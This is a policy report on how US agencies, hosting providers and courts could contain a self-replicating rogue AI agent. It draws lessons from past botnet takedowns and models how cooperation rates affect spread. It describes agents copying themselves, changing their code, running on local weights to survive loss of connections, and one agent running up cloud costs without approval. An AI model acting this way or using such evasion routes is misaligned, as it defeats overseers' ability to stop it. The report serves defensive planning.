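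The weight publisher's staff know the original model best. Officials should ask for their help, even if the publisher is Chinese, and check any answers against the public weights, but they should keep working while they wait for a reply.

Rival AI laboratories have the most relevant staff, as the RAND players recognised, but they may hesitate to expose a competitor or, more seriously, may themselves be the source. On July 17, OpenAI would have looked like an obvious company to ask for help with the Hugging Face intrusion. Models' refusals are easier to fix. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises responders to plan for blocked requests, and Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house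 before an incident. An agency may well have to use a Chinese model for this, so it would want to settle any objections beforehand.

Security firms can probably help soonest. They investigate break-ins every week, and many victims already have contracts with them. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI used CrowdStrike to check its findings. These firms know less about why a model behaves as it does, and they work for the client that hired them. A government that wanted one firm to connect evidence from hundreds of victims would need its own contract with that firm and permission to share the data.

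Academic and non-profit researchers fill that gap in expertise, but usually more slowly. METR and Redwood published their findings 44 days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face, and METR (2026) put the cost of the analysis at roughly $400,000 in API credits, which it received free. The Texas A&M method is far cheaper, but it starts from a reported cause, and there may not be one in the first days of an outbreak. These groups could answer narrow questions within days if CAISI had chosen the groups in advance and could send them evidence securely.

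Most victims will have much less expertise than Hugging Face, which had AI specialists, suitable hardware and a detection system built around language models. A school district would have none of these. The government therefore needs a small team on call, led by CAISI and the FBI, with a security firm under contract and a tested open-weight model on isolated computers. The team would first need a copy of a machine that the agent had used, which often only a hosting provider could supply quickly.

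## What can hosting providers do, and what can they be made to do?

A hosting provider can usually stop an agent on its own machines within minutes, and its contract with the customer normally allows this. Identifying the customer running the agent is harder. US law gives investigators several ways to get records from a host, but as of December 2026 no federal agency appears to have a general power to make a host shut down a program without a court order. Most shutdowns would therefore depend on each host choosing to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to an "absence of convening authority". Once copies are running on many organisations' systems, nobody can enforce a shutdown across all of them.

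### What each kind of host can see and stop

| Host | What it can see | What it can stop | Time needed once it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | Sign-up and payment details, hardware use, network traffic | Any customer's machines or account | Minutes |
| GPU-rental market | Often little more than an email address and a payment; the machine's owner may see more | Individual rentals and accounts | Minutes, if someone is on duty |
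| Model-access service | Every prompt and reply, and the account behind them | All inference for an account or key | Seconds to minutes |
| Model repository | Uploads, downloads and the network addresses they come from | New downloads from its own site | Minutes, with no effect on existing copies |
| Domain or network firm | Domain names, network addresses, traffic volumes | A domain name or a relay | Minutes to hours |
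| Owner of a private machine | Everything on it, in principle | The whole machine | Minutes, once someone has reached and convinced the owner |

These times are rough estimates for the technical step alone. Deciding whether a complaint is justified can take much longer.

Large cloud providers know a fair amount about how customers use their hardware but little about why. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing records and basic hardware data would probably let a provider tell whether a customer was training a large model or running one at scale, and how much computing power the job had used. To learn which model it was, the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. Providers routinely cut off accounts, but in 2024 they could not block a particular model, or every model that behaved like a worm, without inspecting customers'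 code or data.

These findings apply only loosely to a rogue agent. Heim and colleagues were considering frontier developers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and an agent on one rented GPU would look like thousands of other small customers. A cloud firm would more likely notice the agent because it was probing other people's computers, or because one of those people complained.

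An agent can expand quickly on a hosting provider's servers. In May 2026, an agent assigned to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists, set up five large Amazon servers and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the work, but the agent had no spending limit and needed nobody's approval. The account belonged to the operator, so Amazon had little reason to intervene, and a runaway agent with a valid account might look just as ordinary to a provider.

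GPU-rental markets connect customers with hardware that belongs to many owners, some of them individuals. The company running the market may know little about a customer, and the hardware's owner may know nothing. But an owner with full control of the machine can often read the files on it. Customers who want to prevent this can sometimes rent "confidential computing" machines, which encrypt data even while a program is using it. Heim and colleagues see this technology as a way for customers to prove what they are running without revealing their data, but it could also hide an agent from its host.

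### Services that run the model for the agent

A model-access service runs open-weight models on its own hardware and sells the output. It can read everything an agent sends it, refuse to answer, and cancel the agent's access key. It can also search for other accounts that send similar instructions, which might reveal more copies. While the agent depends on it, the service has most of the powers of a controlling developer and lacks only the knowledge that comes from having trained the model.

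A large outbreak could be much easier to stop if the copies rely on a model run by a commercial service. If such a service had been running the shared model in the Toronto worm experiment, it could have halted the copies on all 28 machines that lacked a GPU just by cancelling their access.

However, the agent may be able to keep running elsewhere. Many services offer the same popular open models, and an agent can hold keys to several of them or fall back on its own copy of the weights. Some services also promise not to keep customers' prompts, so there may be no history to search. The key may also be stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen logins to AI models, and victims left with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Cancelling a stolen key still cuts off access, but the account will be in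 the victim's name.

### Repositories, networks and private machines

A repository such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page in minutes, but this does not affect copies that people or agents have already downloaded. Removal could slow an agent that downloads fresh weights for each new machine, as Palisade's sometimes did, until it starts copying them from machines it already controls. It would also stop defenders from downloading the model there for their investigation.

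The repository's download records may be more useful than its power to remove files. If an agent fetches an unusual variant each time it spreads, the network addresses behind those downloads are nearly a list of infected machines. For a model with millions of downloads, the infected machines would be hard to pick out among ordinary users.

Domain registrars and firms that relay web traffic can see which addresses communicate, but usually not what they send, because most traffic is encrypted. These companies can most easily disrupt an agent that relies on a fixed domain name, for instance to reach a shared model or exchange messages with other copies. Their intervention would have little effect on an agent that connects directly by IP address or changes domain names often.

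A recent study of sexual images made with AI without the subjects' consent gives an idea of how infrastructure companies handle abuse. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 sites hosting such images. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that 38 of the sites hosted little else. Five companies, led by Cloudflare, provided most of the infrastructure, although such companies' terms often forbid harmful content. Google said it could not investigate without the specific domains, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026). Firms might well act faster against a rogue agent, which is more urgent than a website, but responders should expect the same request for specifics and have exact addresses and times ready before they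 call.

Private machines range from a company's own GPU servers to a TV box in someone's living room. The owner can unplug the machine, but first has to learn that it is infected. An internet provider can warn the owner or disconnect the whole household, which is drastic when only one device is infected. Without a warrant to alter the machine remotely, the government can only ask others to act.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more ambitious control, under which advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them. The licence requirement would not affect chips that people already own.

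### What hosts may do under their own terms

A host can shut down an agent most quickly by enforcing its contract with the customer. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, lets the company suspend an account immediately upon notice if its use poses a security risk to the service or to anyone else. A host with terms like these does not have to prove a crime or establish whether the attacker is a person or an agent.

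These terms let a host act but don't require it to. They are a contract between the host and its customer, so a victim usually can't enforce them. But a host that ignores a detailed complaint can't later claim it didn't know about the problem.

Enforcing terms of service works badly if the account holder is also a victim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from an application that another company's customer had left open, and suspending that customer's account would also have shut down the customer's own work. A careful host would copy the affected machine's memory and disk if it could do so quickly, then isolate the machine and leave the rest of the account running.

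### What hosts may tell the government

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that store or process data for the public may disclose about their customers. Congress wrote it with email and remote data processing in mind, but it very probably covers cloud firms and model-access services too. Because the Act concerns only information, it doesn't prevent a host from shutting down an account, and investigators can't use it to demand a shutdown.

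A host may voluntarily give the government customer data, including the contents of files and messages, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An agent interfering with hospital equipment would create such an emergency, but one emptying bank accounts or stealing computing power probably would not, however large the losses.

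Some of the Act's other exceptions suit this problem better. A host may disclose data with the customer's consent, and a customer whose server an agent has broken into will probably consent. A host may also disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, which helps if the agent has attacked the host itself. And the Act places tighter limits on what hosts tell the government than on what they tell each other. Even without an emergency, a host may give another company its records about an account, though not the account's contents. Unless their own privacy promises or other laws prevented it, two hosts could therefore compare the payment details behind suspicious accounts before either could volunteer them to the FBI.

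If a host won't volunteer information, investigators can compel it. The requirements become stricter as the information becomes more revealing.

| What investigators want | What they need | What it could reveal about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of existing records for 90 days, renewable | A request, with no court involved | Nothing yet, but the host can't delete the evidence |
| Name, address, connection times, network addresses and payment source | A subpoena | Who opened the account, or whose identity the operator used |
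| Other account records, such as connection logs | A court order based on specific facts | Other machines the agent contacted |
| Stored contents, such as prompts, memory files and disk images | Normally a search warrant | The agent's instructions and what it has done |

A 2018 amendment requires American providers to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad. Monitoring an agent's messages in transit falls under separate, generally stricter wiretapping rules.

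A preservation request is the best first step because an investigator can send it within minutes to every host that might be involved. It covers only records that already exist, so it would not make a model-access service start saving prompts it normally discards. A judge can approve an urgent warrant in hours, but the agent may have spread further by then.

Hosts have no general duty to report a suspicious agent. A 2022 law will eventually require many critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, which has asked for views on whether to include specific criteria for cloud providers, according to PolicyRisk. CISA had not yet written the final rule, and PolicyRisk's *DHS Hosts Virtual Meetings on Critical Infrastructure Cyber Rules* (2026) reports that officials were arranging meetings about it for June 2026. Even a strict rule might not cover an agent that had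 rented its server honestly, because the host would have suffered no incident of its own.

### The proposed customer-identification rule

American cloud firms don't have to verify who their customers are. Companies told the Commerce Department that the customer data they collected varied, but that they normally required an email address and a payment method.

The department has been trying to change this since January 2021, when an executive order told it to write identification rules for foreign customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) later recommended similar checks for overseeing the development of frontier models, an idea Microsoft had already proposed. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would make American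 firms that rent out servers verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records, and require foreign resellers to do the same. The bureau worried that attackers could abandon one rented server and quickly move to another, a concern that applies to agents as well as people. The draft's definition of a provider is broad enough to include firms that relay web traffic or translate domain names into network addresses, as Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

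The rule does not appear to be in force. The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the government as processing the responses. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, also describes the rule as unfinished. The rule was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI, which had called for reports when foreigners trained large models. The 2021 order appears to stand, and the national emergency behind it runs until April 1, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The Commerce Department could therefore still finish the part of the rule that requires identifying users.

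Microsoft's latest proposal also implies that no such duty exists yet. On December 8, 2026, its president, Brad Smith, again called on the government to require cloud firms to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Smith presented the checks as extra protection for the growing area of open-weight models. But *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) reports that the checks would apply to providers selling frontier-scale computing power, and that the wider plan exempts open-weight and smaller models. The checks would probably not cover an agent that needs one or two GPUs.

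It would also fall outside the export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will offer significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in export controls. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the larger of Palisade's successful open models ran on two.

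Identity checks may do little to stop a rogue agent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. Some companies told the Commerce Department that capable attackers would evade the checks, and the trade in stolen logins supports that view. The department's draft also doesn't cover American customers, who could lose control of an agent just as easily as foreign ones.

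The checks would work best on people with no reason to lie. If an operator rented a server under a real name and then lost control of an agent, the provider could call them the same day. The draft was aimed at foreign attackers, but against rogue agents it might help most with accidents, and only if it also covered domestic customers.

### Can an agency order a shutdown without a court?

US agencies probably can't force a hosting provider to shut down a rogue agent, except in narrow cases. The FBI can ask a host to act, and many would, but the FBI needs a judge's approval to seize a server. CISA can direct a civilian federal agency to disconnect its own system, including one that runs on a commercial cloud, but it can't order the cloud company to disconnect another customer's system.

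Sanctions come closest to a shutdown order. The Treasury Department can name a foreign person under the national emergency on malicious cyber activity without first getting court approval, and American companies must then stop serving that person. This could cut off a foreign operator's accounts. But the agent itself is almost certainly not a "person" under these rules, so sanctions are of little use while the operator is unknown.

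The Commerce Department's draft would add two "special measures" that let the department ban or restrict accounts. One would apply to particular foreign persons with a pattern of malicious activity, and the other to customers from a foreign country with many such users. Both would require an investigation and consultation with other agencies, so they would suit a persistent group of hackers better than software that spreads quickly. The department can already prohibit some dealings in technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used that power to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. It might be able to ban a Chinese model in the same way, but the Kaspersky decision followed a long investigation, and a ban would not remove existing copies.

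Finally, a section of the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. It is unclear whether a modern data centre counts as such a facility, and a president would use this power only when facing something close to a national catastrophe.

### How many hosts have to cooperate?

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the hosts that do nothing, whether they are hostile, indifferent or just closed for the weekend. Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies, and the number doubles every three days when nobody removes any. The number then grows each day by a factor of

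2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

If responders remove a share *r* of the copies each day, the total shrinks only when 1.26 × (1 − *r*) is less than 1, so they have to remove more than about 21% of the copies every day.

Suppose that cooperating hosts remove 90% of the copies on their machines each day, other hosts remove none, and every copy moves to a newly chosen host each day. If cooperating hosts hold a share *s* of the copies, the share removed each day is 0.9 × *s*, which exceeds 21% once *s* is above about 23%. On these assumptions, a minority of hosts could end the outbreak.

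But copies have no reason to leave a machine where nobody disturbs them. The table compares three patterns of movement, each starting with 600 copies on cooperating hosts and 400 on the others.

| Day | All copies move to new hosts daily | Old copies stay; new ones land at random | Old and new copies stay with the same kind of host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 580 | 580 | 580 |
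| 2 | 336 | 581 | 644 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,280 | 4,030 |
| 30 | 0 | 9,500 | 410,000 |

In the last column, the cooperating hosts remove almost all of their copies within four days, but the 400 copies elsewhere double ten times in a month, to about 410,000. The middle column is probably the most realistic, since a worm searching for victims may try any machine it can reach. In that column, cooperation lengthens the doubling time from three days to about seven but can't end the outbreak, because the uncooperative hosts never remove any copies.

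All three patterns give the same total after one day, so officials could see the number of copies fall by 42% and conclude that the response was working when it was about to fail. They would learn more by counting the copies on each host separately and watching the hosts where the number doesn't fall.

Delay also has a large effect. In the favourable case, where every copy keeps moving, if the cooperating hosts removed 90% of their copies only once every three days, they would have to hold about 56% of all copies for the total to shrink. If they did so only once a week, they would have to hold 89%.

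Real outbreaks would not follow these curves for long, because the agent would start to run out of vulnerable machines, particularly ones with GPUs, and hosts would improve with practice. Copies spread over many machines have no single off switch, as Air and colleagues rightly say, but copies on uncooperative hosts may still buy inference from a cooperative service, which could stop them by cutting off their access. It therefore makes sense to find out where the agent gets its inference before spending days trying to shut down individual machines.

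### Wrongful shutdowns, privacy and cost

Fast shutdowns will sometimes hit the wrong customers. In a hypothetical case, a host has 100,000 GPU customers, 50 of whom have a copy of the agent on their machines. A detector that catches 90% of the copies and wrongly flags only 1% of other customers would flag 45 of those 50 customers and about 1,000 others. Shutting down everyone flagged would cut off about 22 customers without the agent for each copy stopped, and the customers wrongly cut off could include a hospital.

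Axios reports that OpenAI now tells its responders to pause activity that its monitors flag unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule is sensible for a company's own agents, where a mistake loses some research time, but a host that applied it to customers would interrupt many legitimate businesses. The host could reduce the harm by pausing a machine without deleting anything, or by blocking only its outgoing connections, while someone checks. Searching for evidence taken from a captured copy of the agent, such as the address it contacts for inference, would produce far fewer false alarms than a general search for busy GPUs.

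Finer controls would also help. The software firm MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. Hosts that rent out bare machines usually can't be this precise because they don't know which programs on a machine belong to the agent.

Privacy is a harder problem for small agents than for frontier models. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight by cloud firms need not intrude much on individuals, because it would focus on a few corporations using enormous amounts of computing power. But finding an agent on a single GPU by general monitoring would require hosts to watch ordinary customers and model-access services to search private prompts. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected even to the narrower Commerce draft. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce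 Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), it warned that the draft could undermine trust in American cloud firms by making the government appear to interfere with their foreign users. If those users moved to hosts abroad, American investigators would have less access to them.

Searching for specific identifiers is a better compromise. Once investigators have a key, a network address or a distinctive line from the agent's instructions, a host can check for that item without reading everything else. This would miss copies that had changed too much to match, but it would expose far fewer customers to inspection.

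The Commerce Department accepts that identity checks would impose costs on at least some providers, and small GPU-rental firms would be most affected. Hosts already have a reason to look for runaway agents, because they may not get paid. Amazon eventually cut the DN42 operator's bill from $6,531 to $1,894, and an agent using stolen cards or logins could leave a host with much larger losses. But these losses do not grow with the damage an agent does to other people. If a runaway agent pays on time, its host has a commercial reason to wait for better evidence before shutting it down, because the host would bear most of the cost of a mistake.

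## Can the government remove an agent from machines whose owners do not act?

If neither the owner nor the host acts, the FBI can ask a judge for permission to remove harmful software remotely from machines in the United States. It has removed malware this way several times since 2021, without the owners' consent or the malware developers' help. These operations worked because the copies of the malware shared some feature that investigators could exploit, such as the address of the server that controlled them. An agent that runs on its own copy of a model's weights may have no such feature, so the FBI could lack a quick way to remove it even with a judge's permission.

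### Conficker, 2008 to 2010

Conficker, a worm that appeared on November 21, 2008, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. It joined infected computers into a botnet, a network of machines that run commands from whoever controls the malware. Each day the worm generated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions, so its author could reach the whole network by registering just one.

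The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a DHS-funded study, describes how volunteers responded to the Conficker worm. Researchers worked out the worm's formula for generating domain names, so they could produce the same lists in advance. From early February 2009, a group that included Microsoft, several domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, registered or blocked the names before the worm's author could use them. The group had no court order and relied on the registries' cooperation. ICANN waived its fees, which mattered because the security firm behind an earlier effort against another botnet, Srizbi, had run short of money after about two weeks.

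Four days after the group announced its existence, a new version of Conficker appeared that could update itself without contacting a domain. The next version generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, most of them national ones such as .cn. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the names, so one unblocked name would have reached about 1% of the infected computers in a day. The group blocked most of the names. But nearly a million computers had already moved to this version, some of them because volunteers missed a few names from the older lists in March. Infected computers could now also pass updates directly to each other, which blocking domains would not prevent.

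Almost everyone interviewed for the study thought the group had kept the author from using the botnet for a major attack. That is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody identified the author or learned what the botnet was for. The clean-up went badly. At least five million computers were still infected when the study was written, and one description of it was "absolute failure". The federal government did little beyond paying for some of the technical analysis, and one member of the group described its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

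### Coreflood, 2011

In April 2011, the US government acted against Coreflood, malware that had been stealing passwords and banking details for nearly a decade. The Department of Justice sued 13 unidentified defendants for fraud and illegal interception, and seized 29 domain names and the five servers that sent commands to infected computers. A federal court in Connecticut issued a temporary restraining order that let the government run substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, a substitute server sent a command for Coreflood to stop running.

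This worked partly because Coreflood was old. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that Coreflood, unlike many newer botnets, did not check that commands came from its controllers. The command had to be repeated because Coreflood restarted whenever the computer did.

Within ten days, the number of daily requests from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Computers abroad never received the stop command, so much of the decline must have had other causes. The US government credited antivirus companies, which could catch up with Coreflood once it could no longer update itself, and victims, who were disconnecting or cleaning their machines once they heard about the infection. Still, the stop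 command gave victims time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without also having to stop a data leak.

The government uninstalled Coreflood only for owners who agreed in writing. By June it had cleaned about 19,000 of the hundreds of thousands of infected computers, Krebs on Security (2011) reported. Although owners could opt out of the stop command, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called even that command "an extremely sketchy action to take", Krebs on Security reported at the time.

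### Exchange servers, 2021

Ten years later, the FBI deleted malicious software without asking the owners first. In January and February 2021, hackers used unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs email servers, to plant web shells. These small scripts let an outsider control a server. Microsoft publicised the flaws on March 2, and owners removed the scripts from thousands of machines, but hundreds remained at the end of the month.

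The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* reports that on April 13 the FBI removed the remaining web shells of one hacking group. It sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete only that web shell. The FBI knew where each one was on its server, so it could tell the court exactly what it would remove. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* emphasises that the owners had neither agreed nor been told. The FBI tried to notify them afterwards. It did not repair the flaws or look for other malware, so a server could still be open to attack after the operation.

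### PlugX, 2024 to 2025

PlugX is malware that lets hackers control Windows computers and steal files. One version, which the FBI attributes to a group paid by the Chinese government, spread through USB drives and received commands from a server at a single internet address. French police gained access to that server, and the French security firm Sekoia.io found that a command sent from it could make PlugX delete itself.

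The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* shows how it used this discovery. When an infected computer contacted the server, investigators asked for its internet address to check that it was in the United States and then sent the delete command. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. The FBI obtained nine consecutive 14-day warrants, beginning in August 2024. By the time the last expired on January 3, 2025, the operation had cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

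It is hard to know what share of the infections this was. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over a year. In December 2024 the FBI still believed that many computers remained infected.

### What a court can authorise

The Exchange and PlugX operations used search warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A judge can usually approve searches only within one federal district, which is impractical when malware has spread across the country. Since December 2016, the rule has let a single judge approve remote searches in every district if the investigation concerns illegal damage to computers and the damaged machines are in five or more districts. The FBI must show probable cause that a crime took place, but it doesn't need to name a suspect. In the PlugX application, the FBI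 treated the malware as evidence and an instrument of the crime, so deleting it counted as a seizure.

The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. An agent that broke into a server and installed itself there would almost certainly have damaged it under that definition. If the operator had rented the server honestly, there would be no damage, and the FBI would need an ordinary warrant or the host's voluntary help. It is disputed whether computer crime law covers an agent with no human intent behind it, because the offence cited in the PlugX case requires someone to act "knowingly" and to cause damage "intentionally".

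A warrant also limits what investigators may do. The PlugX warrants did not let the FBI read victims' files or change anything else on their computers. The FBI must make reasonable efforts to notify owners, although a judge can allow a delay. In the PlugX case, the FBI asked to wait until January 11, 2025, so the hackers would not learn of the operation and alter the malware.

The same rule can apply to household equipment. In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, the FBI sought permission to search home and small-office routers that state-sponsored hackers had joined into the KV Botnet. This precedent would be relevant if an agent spread through television boxes.

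The other tool is a civil injunction, as in the Coreflood case. The government sues the people behind the malware, even if it doesn't know their names, and asks the court to order the harm to stop. In a 2017 case against Peter Levashov, who ran the Kelihos botnet, the Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* relied on two statutes that allow such suits against continuing fraud and illegal interception. These statutes would fit an agent that emptied bank accounts better than one that only stole computing power. An injunction can stay in force for months, whereas the PlugX warrants needed renewal every two weeks. But the government has to notify the defendants, and it is unclear whom it would sue if an agent had no operator.

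A warrant therefore looks like the better starting point for a widespread outbreak on hacked machines. An injunction could also help if the agent relied on domain names or servers that the government needed to control for a long time.

### Operations in 2026

No public removal operation appears to have targeted AI-driven malware by early December 2026, though the government kept using the older methods against conventional malware. On November 12, it announced that it had removed Gootloader, which criminals used to prepare ransomware attacks, from more than 100 servers. The Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018. The servers included hacked websites that had helped spread the malware, so cleaning them could protect many more computers. The Toronto worm had a similar weak point in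 its few GPU machines.

The Sality botnet is a closer parallel to an agent with no central server, because its infected computers passed commands directly to each other. In September, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains linked to it (*Russian Malicious Software Operation Dismantled, Feds in LA Say*, 2026). Seizing domains can disrupt a botnet like this, but it doesn't delete anything from the infected computers. Sality had been installing malware for 23 years, which suggests that decentralised malware can be very hard to get rid of, although Sality may also have been a low priority for much of that time.

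Artex, the attack tool that prompted the warnings from CISA and the FBI, remained available even after its developer withdrew it. The developer released it in August and removed the original code from GitHub in October, after criminals had begun using it, but other people already had copies. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several who were still offering it for download. The FBI's alert, quoted by Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, also mentions modified copies and a commercial version.

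The FBI responded with warnings and a 90-day awareness campaign. Otto (2026) reports in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that investigators have linked Artex to breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board. The lack of a removal operation is unsurprising because people run Artex from computers they control, some of them for legitimate security testing, so there is no large group of unwitting owners whose machines the FBI could clean. A removal operation would make more sense against an agent that copied itself onto many people's machines without their knowledge.

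### Which methods would work on an agent?

The table shows what defenders used in these cases and whether an agent with its own weights would offer the same opening.

| What defenders used | Where it worked | Would the agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A server that issues orders | Coreflood, PlugX | Not necessarily, since each copy can make its own decisions |
| A predictable list of domains | Conficker, for the early versions | Only if its software includes one |
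| A built-in command to stop or delete itself | Coreflood, PlugX | Only if its software includes one and accepts the command from outsiders |
| Access left open by the intruder | Exchange | Possibly, if it leaves the same opening on every machine |
| Known file names or locations | Exchange | Probably at first, but the agent may change them |

An agent with local weights differs most from earlier malware in what it can do after defenders cut it off. Conficker mostly waited for orders, so blocking its domains prevented much of the harm even though millions of computers stayed infected. Coreflood could not change without its servers, which gave antivirus companies a fixed target. An agent with local weights can keep choosing targets after losing all its outside connections, as long as it can still reach its victims. It may also change its own code, as the Toronto worm did. Cutting communications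 could stop copies from sharing what they learned, but each copy could still work alone.

Copies without weights are more like conventional malware, since they depend on another machine to run the model. That machine is also the best place to look for infected computers, because each one has to connect to it. The PlugX warrants identified infected computers by their contact with a known server.

An agent that escaped by accident would probably be easier to remove than one designed to spread. Its operator is likely to have used popular software such as OpenClaw, with standard folder names and perhaps a remote control feature. Investigators could study this software in advance and test ways of shutting it down. An operator who had lost track of the copies but still had the right keys might also be able to give investigators a working stop command. Someone who releases an agent on purpose has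 good reason to avoid standard folder names and leave out remote control.

Unlike older malware, agents read text and act on it, so a message placed where an agent will read it might also persuade it to stop. No public operation appears to have tried this. It would be unreliable, since different copies could respond differently, and a badly worded message might make an agent do something worse. Investigators could test messages on a laboratory copy first, and would probably still want a warrant before using them on other people's machines.

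A rogue agent would be harder to identify by its files than the Conficker worm was. *KYE Conficker* explains that the worm's file names only looked random, so defenders could predict them and find it. An agent's most recognisable file is the model itself, but many innocent companies have exactly the same file. If the FBI deleted every copy of GLM-5.2 it found, it would also disable the systems of people who had downloaded the model legally, including Hugging Face's own defenders. A removal tool would therefore have to look for the agent's software, memory files or instructions, which are smaller and easier for the agent to alter.

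### Are agents easier to find?

In most respects, an agent with its own weights is much easier to notice than ordinary malware. Conficker avoided attention by using little computing power and bandwidth, as The Rendon Group's study explains, but such an agent can't do that so easily. Conventional malware usually takes up a few megabytes at most, a tiny fraction of the size of a capable model's weights, and it rarely needs a GPU. A copy of the agent without weights avoids both problems but has to repeatedly send requests to a model elsewhere.

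Many owners never look for these signs, and hosting and internet providers may mistake heavy GPU use or a large download for normal business. The FBI can't see the signs from outside unless somebody reports them. It also can't search private machines at random, because it needs some evidence about a particular machine before a judge will approve a search.

Scanning the internet can supply some of that evidence. By early November 2026, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles that anyone could reach. The FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says the true number of installations is probably much higher, because many sit behind firewalls or on private networks. A count of an agent's copies would be incomplete for the same reason, since infected machines behind a company firewall may be invisible to outsiders even if their GPUs are running at full power.

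These signs will weaken as small models improve, but for now the machines most valuable to an agent are also the easiest to spot. It therefore makes sense for the FBI to start by asking cloud companies, universities and other owners of large GPU servers to check their machines.

### Speed and reinfection

Past operations were slow compared with how quickly an agent might spread. The Exchange operation, the fastest of the three court-approved ones, came six weeks after Microsoft publicised the flaws. That is long enough for an agent's copies to double 14 times if they double every three days. The PlugX operation removed an average of about 33 infections a day, too few to contain even 1,000 copies doubling that quickly.

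These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the FBI. It waited for computers infected with PlugX to connect, and PlugX had been around for years, so a few more weeks made little difference. Court approval can also be quick, since an FBI agent can swear to an application by telephone, as happened in the PlugX case. Most of the delay would probably come from finding something the copies have in common, building a removal tool and checking that it doesn't damage a hospital's or a bank's systems.

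The government could do part of that work before an outbreak. The FBI and the Justice Department could draft a template warrant application for self-copying agents, agree on what evidence would justify a warrant, and build and test removal tools for the most popular agent programs. This preparation could save days if the agent used common software, which is the more likely case. It would not guarantee a quick removal, because an agent might use unfamiliar software.

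They should also decide whether to pause an agent before deleting it. Coreflood's stop command is a useful precedent because restarting the computer undid it, so a mistake would have caused little lasting harm. A pause would also preserve the agent's memory and instructions, which investigators need in order to find other copies. Copying the files that hold them is more intrusive than anything in the PlugX warrants, because those files may contain the owner's private data or passwords stolen from other victims. A judge might reasonably insist that investigators copy only the agent's own files and keep them no longer than necessary.

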